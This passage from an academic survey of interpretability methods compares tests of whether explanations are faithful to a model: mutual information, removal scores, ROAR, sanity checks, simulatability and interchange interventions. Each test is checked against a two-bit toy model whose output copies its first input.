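Most tests of faithfulness change something, such as an input, the model's weights or an internal state, and check whether the result fits the explanation. The earlier model, whose two input bits are always identical, is convenient for checking these tests. It outputs the first bit, X₁, and ignores the second, X₂. A good test should therefore accept an explanation that names X₁ as the reason for the output and reject one that names X₂.

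### Mutual information as the score

In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) proposed scoring explanations with mutual information. They separate the features Z that an explanation uses from the procedure that explains a prediction in terms of those features. Where X is the model's input and Y is its output, a low I(X;Z) means the features are simple and general, and a high I(Z;Y) means they are faithful. A catalogue of metrics by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes a high I(Z;Y) as a sign that an explanation is correct and complete.

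By that standard, X₂ is a perfect explanation of the two-bit model, because both inputs score one bit, the maximum.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's own experiment shows a similar problem. They trained a decision tree to tell which of 12 copyists had written a sample of the Avila Bible, a twelfth-century manuscript, from ten measurements such as the width of the margins. Anyone can read a decision tree's rules, so they knew the right explanation. They then explained one of its predictions with LIME, which fits a simple model to the tree's behaviour near a given input. They used three versions of the features:

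| Features | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Fit of LIME's simple model (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.80 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Three random features overwritten | 3.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Ranges instead of exact values | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

With the original features, LIME ranked those in the tree's rules highest. The overwritten features had lost the distance between columns, which those rules use, and LIME got the direction of some of the evidence wrong. Yet the overwritten features had the highest I(Z;Y) and the best fit. The ranges had the lowest scores but led to a more accurate explanation than the overwritten features did.

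The data-processing inequality implies that overwriting features cannot add information about the output, so the rise from 0.49 to 0.51 must be an estimation error. The score is also an average over the whole dataset, but the explanation was for a single input.

Mutual information is an even weaker check on methods trained to maximize it, such as Chen, Song and colleagues' selector L2X, because a high score shows only that the training worked. L2X's single-pixel code for digits would score very well. EVAL-X detects that code, but it also gives X₂ a perfect score.

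Researchers disagree on whether an explanation should carry more or less information about the input. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, lists carrying little information as a sign of parsimony. Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, treat carrying more information as a sign of relevance, because it goes with fewer invented details. Both readings are reasonable, but neither concerns how the model reached its output.

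### Removing the evidence

If a model relied on certain words, deleting them should make it less confident, and keeping only those words should leave its confidence intact. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two scores for a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer, r the rationale, and x∖r the text without it:

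comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to a review being negative. If that probability falls to 40% when the rationale is removed and to 90% when only the rationale is kept, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. For methods that rank words instead of selecting them, the benchmark averages the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

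These are the results for one classifier of film reviews, with four ways of ranking its words. The agreement column measures how well each ranking matches the words that people had marked:

| Ranking | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

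Attention weights agreed best with people, but LIME did best on both removal scores, so the most plausible ranking was not the most faithful by this measure. LIME has an advantage here, however, because it builds its ranking by altering the input and observing how the same model responds.

DeYoung and colleagues did not calculate removal scores for models whose predictor receives only the rationale. They considered these models faithful by construction, as long as the extractor and predictor are independent. Joint training breaks that condition, as the codes in Holvoet's fact-checking models show.

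For the two-bit model, the verdict depends on what the tester puts in place of a missing bit. One option is always to use 0. Another is to infer the missing bit from the one that remains:

| Replacement | Feature named | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | X₁ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always 0 | X₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Inferred from the other bit | X₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Inferred from the other bit | X₂ | 0 | 0 |

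Replacing X₁ with 0 changes the output half the time, when X₁ was 1, but replacing X₂ with 0 never changes it, so the test rejects X₂. Filling in the missing bit by inference instead restores it perfectly, so the output does not change in any of the four cases and the test cannot distinguish the explanations.

Removal can also make an important feature look unimportant. If the model computed X₁ OR X₂, it would use both bits, but replacing just one with 0 would never change the output, so comprehensiveness would be zero for either bit alone. Dingeto's claim reversal has the same weakness.

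### Inputs that never occur

Replacement with 0 produces the right result for X₂ only because it gives the model pairs such as (0,1), which never occur in the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that whether to allow such inputs depends on the purpose. Setting features independently of one another shows which ones the model uses, while inferring missing values from the other features shows which ones are informative in the data.

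In one study, researchers trained a linear model on a health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Shapley values computed by setting features independently gave body mass index no credit. Those computed by inferring missing values gave it some, because it correlates with features the model used.

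In a second experiment, they ranked the features behind a model's predictions that loan applicants would default, then set the top-ranked features to their average values. Resetting the features chosen by the independent version lowered the predicted risk far more, so that version would be more useful to a rejected applicant. But the inferred version was better at finding the 40 genes, among 1,000 candidates, that determined a simulated drug response. The model had picked only some genes from groups of correlated ones, and the inferred version recovered more of the true causes by spreading credit across each group.

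The two versions can also differ when the copy is imperfect, as in an example from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023). Suppose X₂ matches X₁ 90% of the time, and both are 1 in the input being explained. Inferring missing values gives X₂ a credit of 0.20, slightly less than the 0.25 for an exact copy, while setting the bits independently gives X₂ zero credit.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) adds that inferring missing values requires a second model, of how the features relate. It also notes that crediting a feature the original model doesn't use can be useful when that model uses a proxy for it, as when a lender's use of neighbourhoods amounts to discrimination by race.

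The dispute continues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland favour inferring missing values in risk management, because impossible inputs can give highly correlated features implausibly large credit. It also describes a compromise that sets features by intervention but uses only realistic combinations. The compromise would not help when two features are exact copies, because the only realistic combinations are then (0,0) and (1,1).

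Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, also object to unfamiliar inputs, but on the grounds that a model's response to them depends largely on chance factors, such as the initial weights, which people do not expect an explanation to reflect. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and a tester replaces each word with a mask symbol that never appeared in training. Every importance score then compares the model's response to the word with its response to the mask, and training did not determine the response to the mask.

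One remedy is to add a heavily masked copy of every example to the training data, with the same label. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. It lets researchers test the same model that performs the task, whereas EVAL-X scores explanations with a separate network.

But masked training can also change which features the model uses. A model that uses only X₁ would predict poorly whenever the mask hid X₁, so masked training would lead it to use X₂ as a substitute. A test might then accept X₂ as an explanation, which would be correct for the new model but not for the original one.

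Hase and colleagues also searched for the words that gave the best removal scores. Their search beat the second-best method by up to 5.4 points for sufficiency and 17 for comprehensiveness. A high removal score, like high mutual information, is weak evidence of faithfulness when the method directly optimises that measure.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much unfamiliar inputs can distort a removal test. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the loss came from unfamiliar inputs rather than missing information.

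Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), avoids this effect:

1. An explanation method ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. The program replaces the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. New networks train from scratch on the altered images.
4. The method's score is the new networks' accuracy, averaged over five runs. Lower accuracy is better, because it means that the method had found pixels with information that the rest of the image could not replace.

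Three common methods, including gradients, did no better than ranking pixels at random. Only two techniques, both of which combine many noisy copies of a map, clearly outperformed the random ranking.

Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which four were informative. They removed features according to the worst possible ranking, which put the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

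ROAR cannot reject X₂ as an explanation in the two-bit model. If the tester removes either bit, a new model trained on the remaining data reads the other bit and is always right. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a feature is removed, and therefore recommend testing several levels of removal. Removing both bits lowers accuracy to 50%, but it does so whichever bit was given as the explanation.

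The problem is that ROAR explains the behaviour of new models. It also rewards features of the ranking that have nothing to do with the original model, as Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, demonstrated with photographs of birds. They removed pixels in two ways, neither of which used any information about a model:

| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
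| Scattered at random | 75.6% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle in a random place | 65.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% |

The figures are accuracies after retraining. A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but a rectangle may cover the whole bird. ROAR would therefore rank the random rectangle as a much better explanation than the scattered pixels.

Song and colleagues then blurred the maps that real explanation methods produced. By the data-processing inequality, blurring a map cannot add information about the model. Blurring still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the score on ROAD, a variant of ROAR, in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported the effect with an explainer based on the information bottleneck. Two rival methods with smoother maps scored slightly better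 than this explainer, and smoothing its map closed the gap.

### Randomising the model

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) for methods that highlight the important pixels of an image. In one check, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

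Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer, changed in both checks. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, barely changed when the weights became random. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no model. Such maps can look convincing because they trace the object, but they would not help anyone find a fault in the network.

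The result sometimes depended on how the researchers compared maps. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised many layers, and the ranking of pixels changed little if they ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. When they included this distinction, the correlation between rankings fell to zero almost immediately.

The results of sanity checks also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained a separate network to name each. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and gave visibly different maps for a random network. It therefore passed, although it had failed the original checks. When an image contains only one object, a good map of a trained network and a poor map of a random one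 may both trace that object.

A method that always selects X₂ would fail a randomisation check, because its output does not depend on the model. But a method can pass the check and still be wrong. Suppose the model outputs w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. When both bits are 1, Shapley values that infer a missing bit from the other give each bit a credit of (w₁ + w₂)/4, or 0.25. With random weights of 0.3 and −0.8, each gets −0.125. The explanation changes with the model, but it always gives X₂ as much credit as X₁, even when w₂ = 0.

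Heap and colleagues' comparison of trained and random language models follows the same logic. Such a check can rule out a method whose explanations do not depend on what a model has learned, but it does not assess any single explanation.

### Predicting what the model will do

Another test is whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour, a property known as simulatability. Written explanations may do this simply by giving the answer away. Zhu and Rudzicz, for example, had ChatGPT complete sentences of the form "The label is ... because". ChatGPT already had the label, so an explanation could carry full information about it just by repeating it.

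Peter Hase and colleagues proposed a correction in 2020, leakage-adjusted simulatability. An explanation leaks if an observer can name the model's output from the explanation alone, without the input. The score averages the observer's improvement separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then gives the two averages equal weight:

LAS = ½ (gain when leaking) + ½ (gain when not leaking)

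Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 25 percentage points, while the other 20 do not raise it at all. The ordinary average is 20 points, but the adjusted score is 12.5. Another measure, REV, counts only the usable information an explanation adds beyond a "vacuous" one. Zhu and Rudzicz also mention a test that trains a student model and measures how much the explanations improve its performance.

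These corrections penalise explanations that only repeat the answer, but they do not establish that a reason which adds information is the model's own. Asking about a different input is a harder test, since knowing the first answer is no longer enough. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to language models' explanations of their own answers. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will decide about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. In both cases, the predictor also sees the first patient's details and the original answer. The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

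NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of its errors, so NSG is 33%. A negative score means the explanations mislead the predictor.

The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using five predictors. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. The questions in each pair differed in at most two features. Explanations improved prediction accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Averaged over models, NSG was lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and highest for diabetes, at 42.8%.

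Some explanations were badly wrong. In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed incorrectly after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

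An explanation might also be useful because it draws on general knowledge of the subject. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model that gave the same answer but came from another family. Models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on NSG in all five families, which is evidence that they contain some knowledge specific to the model. But the replacements still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so a high NSG mostly reflects reasons that another capable model could have supplied without access to the first model's internal states.

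Mayne and colleagues chose pairs from real data because artificial edits can produce incoherent cases, such as medically inconsistent patients. But using only real data also prevents the test from rejecting the false explanation that the model copies X₂. Suppose an observer knows that the model outputs 1 for (1,1) and must predict its output for (0,0), and that without an explanation the observer would be right half the time. The false explanation makes the observer right every time, for an NSG of 100%. For the artificial inputs (0,1) and (1,0), it would make every prediction wrong, for an NSG of −100%. If X₂ were an imperfect copy of X₁, real data would include some inputs where the two differ, but perhaps too few to affect the average NSG much.

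Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested faithfulness by editing the inputs. They asked a model which words it needed for its answer, blacked out those words and repeated the question in a new session, where the model could reply "unknown". If the model could still answer, the words were not necessary. They also asked models to edit a text so that the answer would change, then checked whether the model's answer changed.

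The results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, edits worked only for film reviews, while lists of important words worked only for two of the other three tasks. This test would reject X₂, because the model could still answer from X₁ after X₂ was blacked out. But it would accept an explanation that named both bits, and a model could pass by blacking out the entire text.

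### Models with a known mechanism

Tests would be much easier to judge if researchers knew how the model worked. One way to know is to build the model around a chosen mechanism. The decision tree for medieval copyists is a simple case, because its rules are the complete computation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues withheld body mass index from their health survey model, so any credit given to that feature was a mistake about the model.

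Some tests use models with more elaborate known mechanisms. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers then know what each part of the transformer computes and can compare an explanation with the program step by step.

If the researcher has written the rule "output X₁" into the weights, an explanation that names X₂ fails this kind of test. Training a network on both bits would not establish which rule it uses, because reading X₁, reading X₂ and averaging the two all give the same training loss. The researcher would have to withhold X₂ or inspect the weights to know. Similarly, a network trained on a synthetic dataset may not have learned the rule that generated the labels.

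Even if a method perfectly explains a model built with a known mechanism, the result applies to ordinary models only to the extent that they resemble the built one. A compiled program has distinct intermediate steps, whereas a trained network may spread a step over many units or combine several partial strategies. Failure is more informative, because there is little reason to trust a method on an unknown mechanism if it misdescribes a simple known one.

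### Swapping internal states

The most direct test for a model whose intermediate steps nobody designed is to change those steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the stages of a faithful explanation to be "locatable", meaning they match particular layers of the model. A researcher can then replace the intermediate result at one of those layers and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

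Suppose that a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and that somebody claims it first computes a + b and stores the sum in a certain group of units. The test, known as an interchange intervention, works as follows:

1. Run the network on 2, 3 and 4. The output is 9.
2. Run it on 6, 1 and 5, and record the state of the group. If the claim is right, this state represents 7.
3. Run the network on 2, 3 and 4 again, but put the recorded state in place of the group's own.
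4. Compare the output with the prediction, which is 7 + 4 = 11.

If the group instead stored b + c, the recorded state would represent 6 and the network would output 2 + 6 = 8. Repeating the test on many pairs of inputs gives an accuracy, which is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this procedure from 2021 onwards as part of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system.

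Suppose that in the two-bit model, one internal unit stores X₁ and another stores X₂, but only the first affects the output. One possible explanation is that the output depends on the unit that stores X₂. If so, copying this unit's state from a run on (1,1) into a run on (0,0) should change the output from 0 to 1. The output stays at 0, so the explanation fails the test. Both runs use natural inputs, although the combination of internal states would not normally occur.

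The test is weaker if the researcher can choose the location afterwards. On natural inputs, the unit that stores X₁ also matches X₂ perfectly. A researcher who believes that the model copies X₂ could pick this unit, swap its state and find that every output agrees with that belief. To find out which input the unit reads, the researcher would still need to try an input where the bits differ or trace the connections leading to the unit.

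This is a small example of a general problem: several explanations can pass the same test. Earlier examples were the flexible maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and the many explanations of one XOR network in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its own learned structure. If they are right, these experiments suggest that current interventions are too permissive to identify it.

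Swaps can also miss real causes. If the output is X₁ OR X₂ and separate units store the two bits, changing one unit from 1 to 0 has no effect while the other remains at 1. Changing it from 0 to 1 when both bits are 0 changes the output. A researcher therefore needs to test swaps in both directions, and sometimes to swap several units at once.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, compares methods for finding the parts of a model that perform a task, and methods for finding where it stores a given variable. The best method for locating variables was a supervised one that learns the right directions from examples of the intended effect. SAE features did no better than the model's own neurons. But a supervised search can succeed only if someone has already proposed the right variable.

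The following table shows which tests would reject X₂ and what other failures each can detect:

| Test | Rejects X₂? | Failures it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the output | No | Missing information about the output |
| EVAL-X | No | Answers encoded in the choice of features |
| Removal, with features set independently | Yes | Features the model does not use |
| Removal, with missing values inferred | No | Features that add nothing to the rest of the input |
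| ROAR | No | Features that a new model can do without |
| Randomisation checks | Only if the method ignores the model | Methods that do not respond to what the model learned |
| Prediction on real inputs | No | Explanations that mislead about ordinary behaviour |
| Prediction on inputs where the bits differ | Yes | Reasons that hold only because features correlate |
| Known mechanism | Yes | Any departure from that mechanism |
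| Swapping internal states | Only if the explanation says where the model stores X₂ | Wrong intermediate steps or locations |
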